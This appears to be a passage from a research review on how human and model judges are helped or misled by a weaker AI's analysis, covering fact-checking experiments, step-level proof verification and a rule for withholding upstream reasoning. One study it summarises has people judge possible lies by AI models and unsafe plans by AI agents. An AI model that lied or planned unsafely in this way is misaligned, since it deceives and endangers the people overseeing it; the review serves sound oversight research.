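### Useful steps behind a wrong answer

Reasoning steps that end in a wrong answer can still help a model that reads them. Yang and colleagues studied wrong but helpful messages of this kind in *Wrong but Useful*. In new runs with Gemma, including these messages raised the rate of right answers by 25.5 points compared with leaving them out and by 20.0 points compared with replacing them with neutral text of the same length, so the benefit came mostly from their content.

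An automatic check found the right answer later in the reasoning of only 6 of the 73 selected messages, so Gemma could rarely have copied it. Presumably a formula, an intermediate result or a suggested approach helped, but the researchers could not identify the useful part. Gemma reused distinctive numbers from helpful and harmful messages about equally often, which suggests it was not simply picking out the good steps.

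The value of these messages depended on which other messages were available. The researchers compared two ways of choosing which message to remove from a set of five. One used each message's measured effect, and the other used only whether its answer was right. About 89 percent of the first method's advantage came from sets in which all five answers were wrong. When a set contained both right and wrong answers, the two methods nearly always did equally well.

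The format may also have made useful errors more common than usual. The model had to state its answer before its reasoning, so it could guess wrong and then describe a sound approach. In a separate experiment on problems that Gemma could solve alone, it got 52.0 percent wrong when it answered first and 32.5 percent wrong when it reasoned first. The researchers did not measure how helpful the reason-first messages were.

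It is also hard to tell in advance which wrong messages will help. Yang and colleagues trained a selector for this purpose, but on new questions it did no better than removing messages at random.

### A four-step example

Suppose a van drives 60 km to a depot at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. It then makes a 180 km trip at the average speed of that round trip. If the driver earns \$20 an hour, how much does the 180 km trip pay? A weak model gives this solution:

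1. The average speed is (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 km/h.
2. The trip takes 180 / 45 = 4 hours.
3. The driver earns 4 × \$20 = \$80.
4. The answer is \$80.

The mistake is in the first step. The van takes two hours to drive out and one hour to drive back, so it covers 120 km in three hours, an average of 40 km/h. The 180 km trip takes 4.5 hours and pays \$90.

| Step | Does it follow from the earlier steps? | Is it true? |
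|---|---|---|
| 1. Average speed is 45 km/h | There are no earlier steps | No, it is 40 km/h |
| 2. The trip takes 4 hours | Yes | No, it takes 4.5 hours |
| 3. The driver earns \$80 | Yes | No, the driver earns \$90 |
| 4. The answer is \$80 | Yes | No, it is \$90 |

A judge that checks each step against the question can catch the error in step 1 and reject the answer. It can then correct the speed and reuse steps 2 and 3, because their method is right. If the judge checks only whether the conclusion follows from the earlier steps, it will find nothing wrong and accept \$80.

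The second kind of check works well on errors like the ones Garcia planted. If the steps correctly led to \$90 and the last line gave \$80, the contradiction would be obvious. But if the flawed steps above ended with "The answer is \$90", the check would reject a correct answer. The check is least useful when a model reasons consistently from one early mistake, the pattern that seemed to hide strong models' errors in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

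Newer models are much better at finding the first wrong step. On a benchmark with five kinds of task, von Recum and colleagues report that GPT-4 found it in 17 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the task, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in 64 to 92 percent. The tasks include sorting words, tracking objects and multi-step arithmetic, where a judge can often check a step by applying a fixed rule. In the van example, the arithmetic in step 1 is correct, so the judge can find the mistake only by checking whether the formula fits the question.

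## People judging with the help of a weaker AI

People also make judgments using an AI's analysis. In much of the research, the AI is more accurate than they are, so following it usually helps, even if they also follow some of its mistakes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), the assistant did better than unaided reviewers on every requirement they had to check, and the reviewers gained more from its good advice than they lost to its bad advice. It is harder to say whether people benefit from an assistant that is less accurate than they are.

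The most detailed test of that case is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the right answer. The people in the experiments, recruited online through Prolific, had no special training in fact-checking but could search the web.

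The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as the assistant's confidence.

The AI was right on 87.7 percent of all the sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters and 80.6 percent for their majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI was right on 60.5 percent and the majority vote on 71.3 percent. Using the raters' verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

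The researchers chose the 62 percent cut-off because it gave nearly the best combined score on these same sentences, so it probably makes the raters look a little better than they are. Still, new groups of raters also did better than the AI on the 280 sentences, even when scored individually.

### Ten versions of the same help

Jain and colleagues then varied how much of the AI's work people saw. Ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people each, rated sentences on which the AI had low confidence:

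- One group worked alone.
- One saw the AI's search results, and another saw the search results plus the quotations it had selected as evidence.
- Four saw the search results, the evidence and the AI's reasoning, with or without its verdicts and with or without its confidence.
- Two saw only the overall verdict, with or without the confidence.
- One saw two full analyses that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate.

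The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences, in percent, for the five groups with the most complete figures. The 45 percent is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results | 68.7 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
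| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | About 45 |
| Two opposed analyses | 64.9 | No clear change | No clear change |

The paper gives two figures for the accuracy of people working alone, 69.3 percent in a chart caption and 67.3 percent in the appendix. The appendix figure is correct, because people scored 71.3 percent on the 60.5 percent of cases the AI got right and 61.5 percent on the rest, which averages to about 67.4 percent. Evidence therefore raised accuracy by 6 points, not the 4 implied by the caption.

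Evidence was the only form of help that produced a significant overall gain. It helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. However, the overall gain's p-value of 0.023 is weak for one of nine comparisons with the unaided group, and the evidence group did not do significantly better than the groups that also saw the reasoning.

The harm from seeing the AI's verdicts is better established. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw both its reasoning and its verdicts did much worse than unaided raters (p < 0.001), whether or not they also saw its confidence. Those who saw the verdict and confidence without the reasoning also did worse (p = 0.042). The declines were not significant for raters who saw only the verdict or who saw the reasoning without the verdict.

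Every assisted group read that the AI could be wrong. Some groups also saw its confidence, which was at most 62 percent on these sentences, and were told they could treat this figure as the chance that its verdict was right. Many people still followed the AI's mistakes despite these warnings.

Paying for accuracy didn't prevent it either, in a further test where raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 percent of their answers right. On sentences the AI had got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4 to 67.1 percent, so some had evidently not been trying their hardest. But raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus. With the bonus, evidence no longer significantly improved overall accuracy (72.4 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for unaided raters).

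### Why a stronger judge has more to lose

Advice can correct a judge only when the judge would have been wrong and the adviser is right. It can mislead the judge into a new error only when the judge would have been right and the adviser is wrong. Cases where both are right count equally toward the accuracy of each, so

P(judge right, adviser wrong) − P(judge wrong, adviser right) = P(judge right) − P(adviser right).

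A judge who is more accurate than the AI therefore has more right answers that the AI could mislead them into changing than wrong answers it could help them correct. The difference equals the judge's lead in accuracy. On the 280 sentences, only the unaided raters were right about 24 percent of the time, and only the AI was right about 17 percent of the time. The 7-point difference matches the raters' lead over the AI.

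A stronger judge can still benefit if it follows good advice more readily than bad advice. The group that saw the reasoning and verdicts gained about 9 points on sentences where the AI was right, roughly half the possible gain. It lost about 6.5 points on the others, a little over a quarter of the possible loss. The net gain of 2.5 points was too small to be significant.

Help from a weaker AI becomes less useful, and can do harm, as the judge improves. In a later wave of experiments, with an average of 471 people per group, unaided raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3 to 74.1 percent, and their lead over the AI doubled from 6.8 to 13.6 points. Evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. Raters who saw the AI's full output, including its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, were 70.0 percent accurate, significantly below the unaided group.

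Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, since many raters had done similar tasks before. The waves drew on the same pool but not all the same people, so it is also possible that better raters were more likely to return. Either way, the assistant went from slightly helpful to harmful, though its accuracy did not change.

Practice may also account for much of the apparent benefit of evidence in the study's best result. Between the two waves, 264 people rated the sentences with the evidence in view. Their majority vote was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined accuracy on all 1,918 to 91.3 percent, compared with 89.3 percent in the original unaided experiment. But many of these raters were more experienced than the earlier group, and individually they scored 75.1 percent on the 280 sentences, only a point above the unaided raters in the later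 wave.

### Two opposed analyses

In the debate condition, raters saw one analysis arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. Each included search results, evidence, reasoning and a verdict. Raters over-relied heavily on a single analysis of this kind, but showed no over-reliance when they saw the opposing pair. The pair also did not help them when the AI's majority verdict was right. Their overall accuracy with the pair was 64.9 percent, slightly but not significantly below that of unaided raters.

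The simplest explanation is that people ignored the analyses. The pair contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides. Two confident arguments may also have cancelled each other out without making it easier to see which was right. The experiment had a single round with no rebuttals, so it provides little evidence about debates in which each side can point out the other's mistakes.

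In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which 80 people checked claims based on Wikipedia. Some saw ChatGPT's arguments both for and against a claim. They over-relied on ChatGPT less than people who saw a single explanation, but were no more accurate than those who only read passages from Wikipedia.

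### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They argue that it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer.

Their main example is a maze. A person has to decide whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the AI says that one does. Without an explanation, the person can only trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less work than finding a path. But this check can only confirm the AI's answer, not refute it, because a bad path doesn't prove that no good one exists.

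The explanation also has to fit the question. If a person has to say which of three exits is nearest, a path to the AI's chosen exit proves very little. Fok and Weld expect showing the shortest path to each exit would help, since the person could then compare them.

Many explanations point to real features of a case that don't determine the answer. In another of their examples, an AI labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. By contrast, a sentence from a trusted source saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm an answer about his birthplace.

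Even a very weak AI is useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80 percent of images correctly and an AI that classifies only 10 percent correctly. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept its correct answers and classify the rest themselves, for an expected accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 percent. The same reasoning gives a ceiling of about 85 percent for individual raters on DeepMind's 280 sentences, but with evidence they reached 73.3 percent.

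Fok and Weld support their account with 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such benefit, and in the remaining three, the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce it without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. Their account would be more convincing if someone had classified the explanations first and then predicted the results.

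DeepMind's results only partly fit the account. Quotations from web pages let people check a factual claim, so it makes sense that they helped. But the groups that saw reasoning and verdicts also had those quotations, and could have checked the AI's verdict just as well as the evidence group. They still followed its mistakes far more often. Evidently, it isn't enough for an explanation to let people check the verdict if it also gives them a reason not to check.

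Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, observed this kind of skipping directly. They gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two source documents that opened with a click. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent of those who saw one of two kinds of written explanation.

But the explanations did not make people significantly more likely to accept a wrong verdict. Acceptance was 36 percent without an explanation, and 32 or 39 percent with one, depending on its kind. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when evidence is close at hand. However, every group saw the AI's verdict, so the study can't show how people would have done with the evidence alone. Participants also had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, which directed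 their attention to the AI's reliability, whereas DeepMind's raters had to judge the sentence itself.

The experiment by Si and colleagues did include people who saw the passages without a verdict. They were right on 73 percent of claims overall, about the same as the 74 percent for people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation and well above the 59 percent for people working alone. On claims where the explanation was wrong, people who read it were right 35 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for people working alone and 54 percent for those who read the passages. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, while reading the explanation took one.

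### Experts and harder judgments

Expertise reduces the harm but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. These figures don't include ratings made without a suggestion, so they don't isolate the harm done by the wrong ones.

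Reasoning can help experts who are able to check it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some also saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with working alone. The gains from a diagnosis with little or no explanation (5.0 points) and from a list of five possible diagnoses (2.5 points) were not significant.

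Step-by-step reasoning did not make the radiologists noticeably more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. They followed about 30 percent of the wrong diagnoses that came with flawed step-by-step reasoning and about 31 percent of those that came with a flawed explanation in the short format. This is broadly what Fok and Weld would expect, because a radiologist can check a statement about a scan against the scan itself. But part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent in the short format. Among the cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference.

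Two follow-ups to DeepMind's study, both led by Rishub Jain, used newer assistants and a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, again selected questions on which the AI, now GPT-5-mini, had low confidence. This time the AI still got more of them right than people alone did, 37.7 percent compared with 28.4 percent, so low confidence doesn't by itself identify cases where people are better.

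When people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose to 38.3 percent. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by a nonsignificant 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly. People who get so few questions right have little accuracy to lose, so this result is only weak evidence that the AI's wrong answers wouldn't harm stronger judges.

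Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a clearer loss. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possible lies by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one condition, people saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The researchers put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence so that people would not just pick the model's top answer.

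The accuracy of a majority vote of three people barely changed, from 62.5 percent without help to 61.7 percent with it. But on items that Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7 to 81.2 percent. Offering alternative answers did little to prevent such errors. On a test of detecting lies, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of the other two was right, people who chose from the three picked the right one only 11 percent of the time.

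The largest fall, 26.3 points, came on a set of factual questions. Sonnet could search the web when the researchers measured its accuracy, but not when it wrote the suggestions, so people may have read advice from a much weaker system than the one tested. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design the comparison between conditions to establish cause and effect. The falls may partly reflect differences between the groups of raters.

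### From people to model judges

The arithmetic of gains and losses applies to any judge. In the hand-off experiments of Gong and colleagues, model judges also showed the same basic pattern, with drafts helping when they were right and hurting when they were wrong in all 25 combinations of judge and benchmark. Telling these judges that a draft was unverified barely reduced the harm, which parallels the finding that accurate warnings don't prevent over-reliance in people.

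Evidence without conclusions helped DeepMind's first groups of raters, but it is less certain to help a model judge. Two findings suggest that it would. A wrong final line caused most of the harm in Garcia's tests, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports that judges did better with the source article than with a reference answer. But none of these experiments tested a strong model judge with only a weaker model's search results and quotations, and then again with the weaker model's reasoning and verdict added.

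People and models may also fail for different reasons. Written explanations led people to open fewer source documents, so removing the explanation can help by getting them to check the evidence again. A model judge already has the evidence in its prompt, and some judges in the hand-off experiments quoted the right passages but still copied the wrong answer. If removing the conclusion helps such judges, it would have to be because they no longer have that answer to copy.

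Evidence can also mislead if a weaker model chooses it badly. DeepMind's system automatically checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, but it could not guarantee that the quotations were relevant or representative. People could run their own searches to find what was missing. A model judge without a search tool would depend entirely on the weaker model's evidence. *Lost in the Noise* found that passages that only look relevant can mislead even a strong model.

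Some researchers suggest having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. Gong and colleagues tried this with model judges, which still abandoned correct answers after seeing it. An ordinary model judge also doesn't learn from one case to the next, so it has no exact equivalent of human practice. The closest counterpart is replacing the judge with a better one. If the model supplying the analysis stays the same, this widens the gap in ability between the two, so analysis that helped the old judge could harm the new one.

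## What a judge needs to be shown

A judge that isn't shown a weaker model's opinion should still be shown the facts. It often can't assess an answer without the answer's source documents or the instructions the answer had to follow. Removing these along with the opinion can leave the judge worse off than the flawed analysis would. In the hand-off experiments, for example, when gpt-4o-mini lacked the relevant paragraphs, it did far better with a draft than without one. Search results and quotations without a verdict seemed to be the safest help for DeepMind's human raters.

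### The same judge with and without the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* measures how much the source material matters to a judge. Its researchers gave a judge the same output and instructions, with or without the material the output was made from. They used seven public datasets covering question answering, summaries, translation, instruction following, fact-checking and arithmetic. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they repeated some comparisons with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

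In one case, a user wanted to know what people typically pay to build an upper storey onto their home. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they were not enough to determine the cost. In three separate runs without the passages, the judge found nothing wrong with this reply. When shown the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of \$100 to \$300 per square foot.

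The three judges checked 1,100 claims from 11 fact-checking datasets. When they saw only the claim, their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587, and guessing would score 0.5. When they also saw the source document, it was 0.775 to 0.795. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but it did much worse without the document than Gemini did with it.

Seeing the source sometimes helps a judge by reducing false alarms rather than by revealing more errors. On news summaries, Gemini flagged 93 percent of the wrong sentences without the article, but also 80 percent of the right ones. With the article, it flagged 84 percent of the wrong sentences and only 31 percent of the right ones. The source barely helped on summaries of long documents. In translations from English, it lowered the share of errors the judge found by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian.

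To separate the source's effect from that of other information, the researchers had two models judge 166 answers, with the question, the source and a list of requirements each shown or hidden in every combination. The models were Gemini and a much smaller one that checks whether claims follow from the source. For Gemini, the source raised recall (the share of errors found) by 0.322, averaged over the orders in which the three inputs could be added. The requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer, while showing the question improved neither recall nor false alarms.

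The 0.322 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had predicted that the source would matter most of the four choices and that the type of judge would hardly matter. But the type of judge had a larger effect on recall (0.181) than the source did (0.105), because the small model flagged every claim when it had no source and so found every error. The researchers calculated the 0.322 afterwards, using only Gemini's results.

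Recall also depends on how researchers match the judge's complaints to the labelled errors. In a larger sample of 400 answers, the source raised recall by 0.263 under a lenient matching rule but lowered it by 0.028 under a strict one. The strict rule is flawed too, because it credits complaints that quote a faulty passage but miss the error. The fact-checking results are better evidence that the source helps, because they need no matching.

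The researchers wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant runs. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most predictions about judges with and without the source held. The failures included every attempt to use information theory to predict which individual answers would benefit. Outsiders can't confirm when the researchers made the predictions, because the repository that records them is private, but the paper lists every failure.

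Showing a judge the requirements can matter as much as showing it the documents. In a later test, a judge saw a response and the user's request, but not the constraints on the response's format, length or wording. When another model revised its responses using this judge's reports, the share of constraints they met fell by 8 percentage points. Telling the model to revise without a report raised the share by about 6 points.

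### Correct references and other poor substitutes

On the news summaries, a reference answer was no substitute for the source article. Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.552 with a correct, human-written reference, no better than the 0.565 it scored with the output alone. With the article, it scored 0.769, but adding the reference lowered that to 0.618 and raised the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged from 31 to 70 percent.

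Two good summaries can include different facts, and the judge seems to have treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported. This is a different problem from grading against a wrong reference answer. The reference helped on questions with only one right answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither reference nor source, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. Part of that advantage is automatic, because a right answer repeats the reference.

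An irrelevant source can also look useful if researchers measure only recall. Gemini found 76 percent of the errors when given the source for a different answer, up from 61 percent with no source, but its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the correct source, it found 92 percent of the errors and made 7.5 false alarms per such answer.

Even the user's question can mislead a judge that has no source. On one dataset, removing the question raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.790, though the researchers had expected it to hurt. The judge rejected 54 percent of right answers when it saw the question and 20 percent when it didn't. The researchers suggest that the judge came up with its own answer to the question and used that as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is tentative.

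### How much of the source, and in what form

The researchers also presented the same sources to Gemini in five ways, using the 166 answers from the earlier test.

| What the judge received | Share of errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full source | 0.927 | 3.36 |
| Only the three sentences nearest each claim (11% of the source) | 0.908 | 3.73 |
| The source without those sentences | 0.870 | Almost three times the full source |
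| Numbered sentences, with a citation required for each complaint | 0.922 | 2.88 |
| A graph linking claims to evidence | 0.979 | 18.39 |

The paper concludes that the form of what a judge is shown matters more than the amount. Showing the judge a tenth of the source worked nearly as well as showing all of it, while showing the graph caused more than five times as many false alarms. But the judge needs the right tenth, because removing those sentences nearly tripled the false alarms.

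The graph was the closest thing in this test to a weaker model's analysis. The small model had marked which source sentences supported or contradicted each claim, and Gemini read those links as text. On a larger set of answers, the small model, judging from the graph itself, made fewer false alarms than Gemini. Gemini evidently didn't gain that accuracy from reading the graph.

Asking the judge to restate the source before giving its verdict didn't help either. On long summaries, this lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were mostly faithful. Restating the judging instructions at similar length did no better, so the problem may have been the extra text rather than lost detail. The researchers ran each test once, with one judge, so the exact effect sizes may not hold elsewhere.

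### Rewriting a solution as small changes

An argument can also depend on an unstated assumption. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) describes a system that rewrites solutions so that judges can see these assumptions. One model solves the problem, and another rewrites the solution as a series of states. Each state lists what the solution has established so far and what it still has to find. Each step between states needs one justification, which can be a cited result, a computation or a fact given in the problem.

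For each step, a judge decides whether the justification accounts for everything that changed:

Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L(eᵢ),

where Δ is the set of changes between the two states and L(eᵢ) is the set of changes that the justification eᵢ allows. For example, suppose a solution goes from x² = 5x to x = 5 by dividing both sides by x. This is valid only if x is not 0, and nothing in the earlier state rules that out. A judge reading the whole solution might overlook the assumption. A judge checking this one change should reject it.

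Saldivar and Slivinski tested the format on 95 proofs from 15 fields, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5, with web search, judged the proofs either step by step in this format or as a whole.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught reading the whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 (90.6%) | 20 (62.5%) |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 (100%) | 18 (90%) |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 (95%) | 19 (95%) |
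| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 (92.9%) | 13 (92.9%) |
| All | 95 | 90 (94.7%) | 79 (83.2%) |

Nine of the 11 extra errors caught were hidden premises. The other two were fabricated citations, too few to rule out chance. This pattern fits the theory behind the format, since a wrong number is visible however the proof is written, and deciding whether a theorem applies takes the same judgment in either format.

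The advantage is less clear on natural errors. Saldivar and Slivinski ran the full system on 185 difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It approved 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key. They also took the 105 answers that each of two whole-solution judges rated highest. For one judge, 97 of these were correct, and for the other, 98.

One of those judges, Claude Opus, also took a test in which it could decide how many answers to approve. It approved 148, of which 134 were right. The solver's original answers were right on 155 questions and wrong on 30, so we can estimate both kinds of error. Theoria approved about 27 percent of the wrong answers, compared with about 47 percent for Opus, but it also rejected 37 percent of the right ones, compared with 14 percent for Opus. Theoria was therefore stricter, but not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It rejected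 some answers because it couldn't express their solutions in the required format.

The two methods made mostly different mistakes. When each approved 105 answers, they made 14 distinct errors between them and shared two. Of the 77 answers that both approved, 74 were right.

The format can't expose every error. If the rewritten problem says "at least" where the original says "at most", every later step can be valid and the answer still wrong. Theoria has a judge compare the first state with the original problem, but Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that subtle misreadings can get past this check. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reports a similar failure in another system, where a verifier that passed all 42 of its own test cases failed in use because the model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems.

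### Showing only what a step depends on

Theoria's judges can see the whole solution while they check one change, but other systems hide most of it. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of hiding earlier steps, using solutions written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, some with further errors added. GPT-4o either saw everything up to the step it was checking, or first picked out the earlier steps that this step relied on and then checked its logic against only those.

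With the narrower view, GPT-4o's average accuracy in classifying steps rose from 68.5 to 79.8 percent on grade-school mathematics and from 66.5 to 76.5 percent on competition problems. Much of the gain came from steps that followed correctly from an earlier mistake. In the grade-school solutions that Llama got wrong, GPT-4o identified 13 percent of these steps with the full context. With the narrower view and an algorithm that traced mistakes through the links between steps, it identified 45 percent. Accuracy on steps that contained a new mistake rose only from 48 to 55 percent.

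The narrower view also led to more false rejections on competition problems. For correct solutions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6 to 91.8 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 90.6 to 51.0 percent. The procedure also split the check into separate questions about arithmetic and logic, so the reduced context may not explain all the gain.

Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026), in *Solver Agent*, use the same principle in a working system for theoretical physics:

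1. The main model records its interpretation of the problem and its assumptions in a shared log called the ledger.
2. It then adds its derivations, while other agents run calculations and save their code and results. Each entry lists the earlier entries it depends on.
3. When the main model considers a step pivotal, it sends the step to a separate verifier. The verifier receives that entry and the full text of the entries it depends on, and nothing else.
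4. The verifier restates the claim, checks whether the listed entries support it, and tries to confirm it independently with its own tools.
5. If the verifier rejects the step, the main model has to correct it and redo any work that relied on it.
6. Before the system releases an answer, another verifier reads the whole ledger and works back from the answer to the original problem.

The step verifier gets the premises it needs without the main model's other arguments or its proposed final answer. Morgensztern and colleagues say that in their experience the system is more reliable than ordinary chat interfaces, and they used it to prove a theorem about singularities in string theory. But they did not compare the step verifier with one that sees the whole ledger, so they did not measure whether withholding this material helps.

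The design also relies heavily on the model it is checking, because the main model chooses which steps to send and lists what each depends on. It can overlook a weak step or omit an assumption. A verifier that sees only earlier entries can also miss the kind of error described in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), where a wrong step is consistent with everything before it and causes a visible problem only later. The final review could catch such errors, but the ledger also contains the step verifier's verdicts, which might sway the reviewer.

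A compromise is to keep the full solution available but give the judge a narrow task. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent looks for possible errors in one part of a solution at a time, with the rest available for reference. Another agent then decides whether each suspected error is real. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) instead has a model expand each step into a more detailed derivation to test whether the step is correct.

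### Four packages for one case

The house-cost reply illustrates the choice. Suppose the upstream model judged the reply accurate and also gave its reasoning: the passages give no total price, so the cost cannot be determined. This reasoning and verdict are invented, but the first two packages in the table match the ones the researchers tested.

| What the judge receives | What it can check | Main risk |
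|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | Whether the reply is consistent and fits what the judge already knows | Missing a false claim about the passages, as the judge did in all three runs |
| The reply and the passages | Whether any passage gives a cost | Overlooking the relevant sentence, especially in a long document |
| The reply, the passages and the restated steps | Also whether the lack of a total price really means that the cost cannot be determined | Checking only the listed steps, or accepting a false premise in them |
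| All of these and the verdict "accurate" | Nothing more, although the verdict is a useful clue if the upstream model is reliable | Adopting the wrong verdict |

The passages matter most here because they contain the fact that shows the reply is wrong. The restated steps give the judge a specific inference to check. A price per square foot is useful information about cost even without a total, so the judge can see where the reasoning fails. But the steps all support the reply, so they also reveal the upstream model's verdict, and removing the word "accurate" would not hide it completely.

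*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared four sets of material that a judge could be shown. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 items (code, documents and presentation scripts) that contained 150 planted errors. Its score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were correct, was 28.6 percent when it saw only the finished work. It scored 23.8 percent when the original prompt was added, 27.1 percent with the full history of how the work was produced, and 21.7 percent with the full history and an earlier review.

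Across repeated runs, the only statistically significant difference was between the finished work alone and the package with an earlier review. Those two conditions also differed in the language of the review. The result is consistent with an earlier opinion making a review worse, but it doesn't show that removing the prompt or the history helps. Opus also produced the original work, so the experiment didn't test a stronger judge reading a weaker model's analysis.

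Starting a new session doesn't necessarily make a reviewer independent. *QED* (2026) describes a system for writing mathematical proofs. An early version used the same model to write and check each proof in separate calls. The checker never saw the writer's working context but still often missed subtle flaws, which the developers attribute to the writer and checker sharing the same habits of reasoning.

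## When to withhold the upstream analysis

Withholding a weaker model's analysis saves the answers it would have spoiled but gives up the ones it would have rescued. Three quantities determine whether the trade pays. Let q be the share of upstream messages that are wrong, h the accuracy a judge gains by not seeing a wrong message, and b the accuracy it loses by not seeing a right one. Withholding every message changes the judge's accuracy by

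qh − (1 − q)b,

so it pays if qh is larger than (1 − q)b. This expression is message value with its sign reversed, split into the part due to wrong messages and the part due to right ones.

A gate withholds only the messages it flags as probably wrong. If a share p of the flagged messages really are wrong, withholding one changes accuracy by ph − (1 − p)b on average, and the gate pays if

p > b / (b + h).

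The share p is the gate's precision, and b / (b + h) is the break-even precision. Withholding everything is the same as flagging every message, which gives a precision of q, so both policies have the same break-even point.

In the invented example of 100 cases, the upstream model was wrong in 40. Seeing its analysis made the judge get 8 fewer of those 40 right, so h is 20 points, and 7 more of the other 60 right, so b is about 11.7 points. The break-even precision is 11.7 / 31.7, or 37 percent. Withholding every analysis has a precision of 40 percent, just above break-even, and yields a net gain of one correct answer.

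### The rule applied to the hand-off experiments

Gong and colleagues measured these quantities on three benchmarks, using gpt-4o-mini both to write the drafts and to judge them with its own evidence. The first column of figures is a percentage of drafts, and h, b and the last column are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Drafts wrong (q) | h | b | Break-even precision | Effect of withholding everything |
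|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 61.3 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 66% | −1.3 |
| LBMusique | 43.8 | 6.7 | 18.9 | 74% | −7.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 13.3 | 1.7 | 25.4 | 94% | −21.8 |

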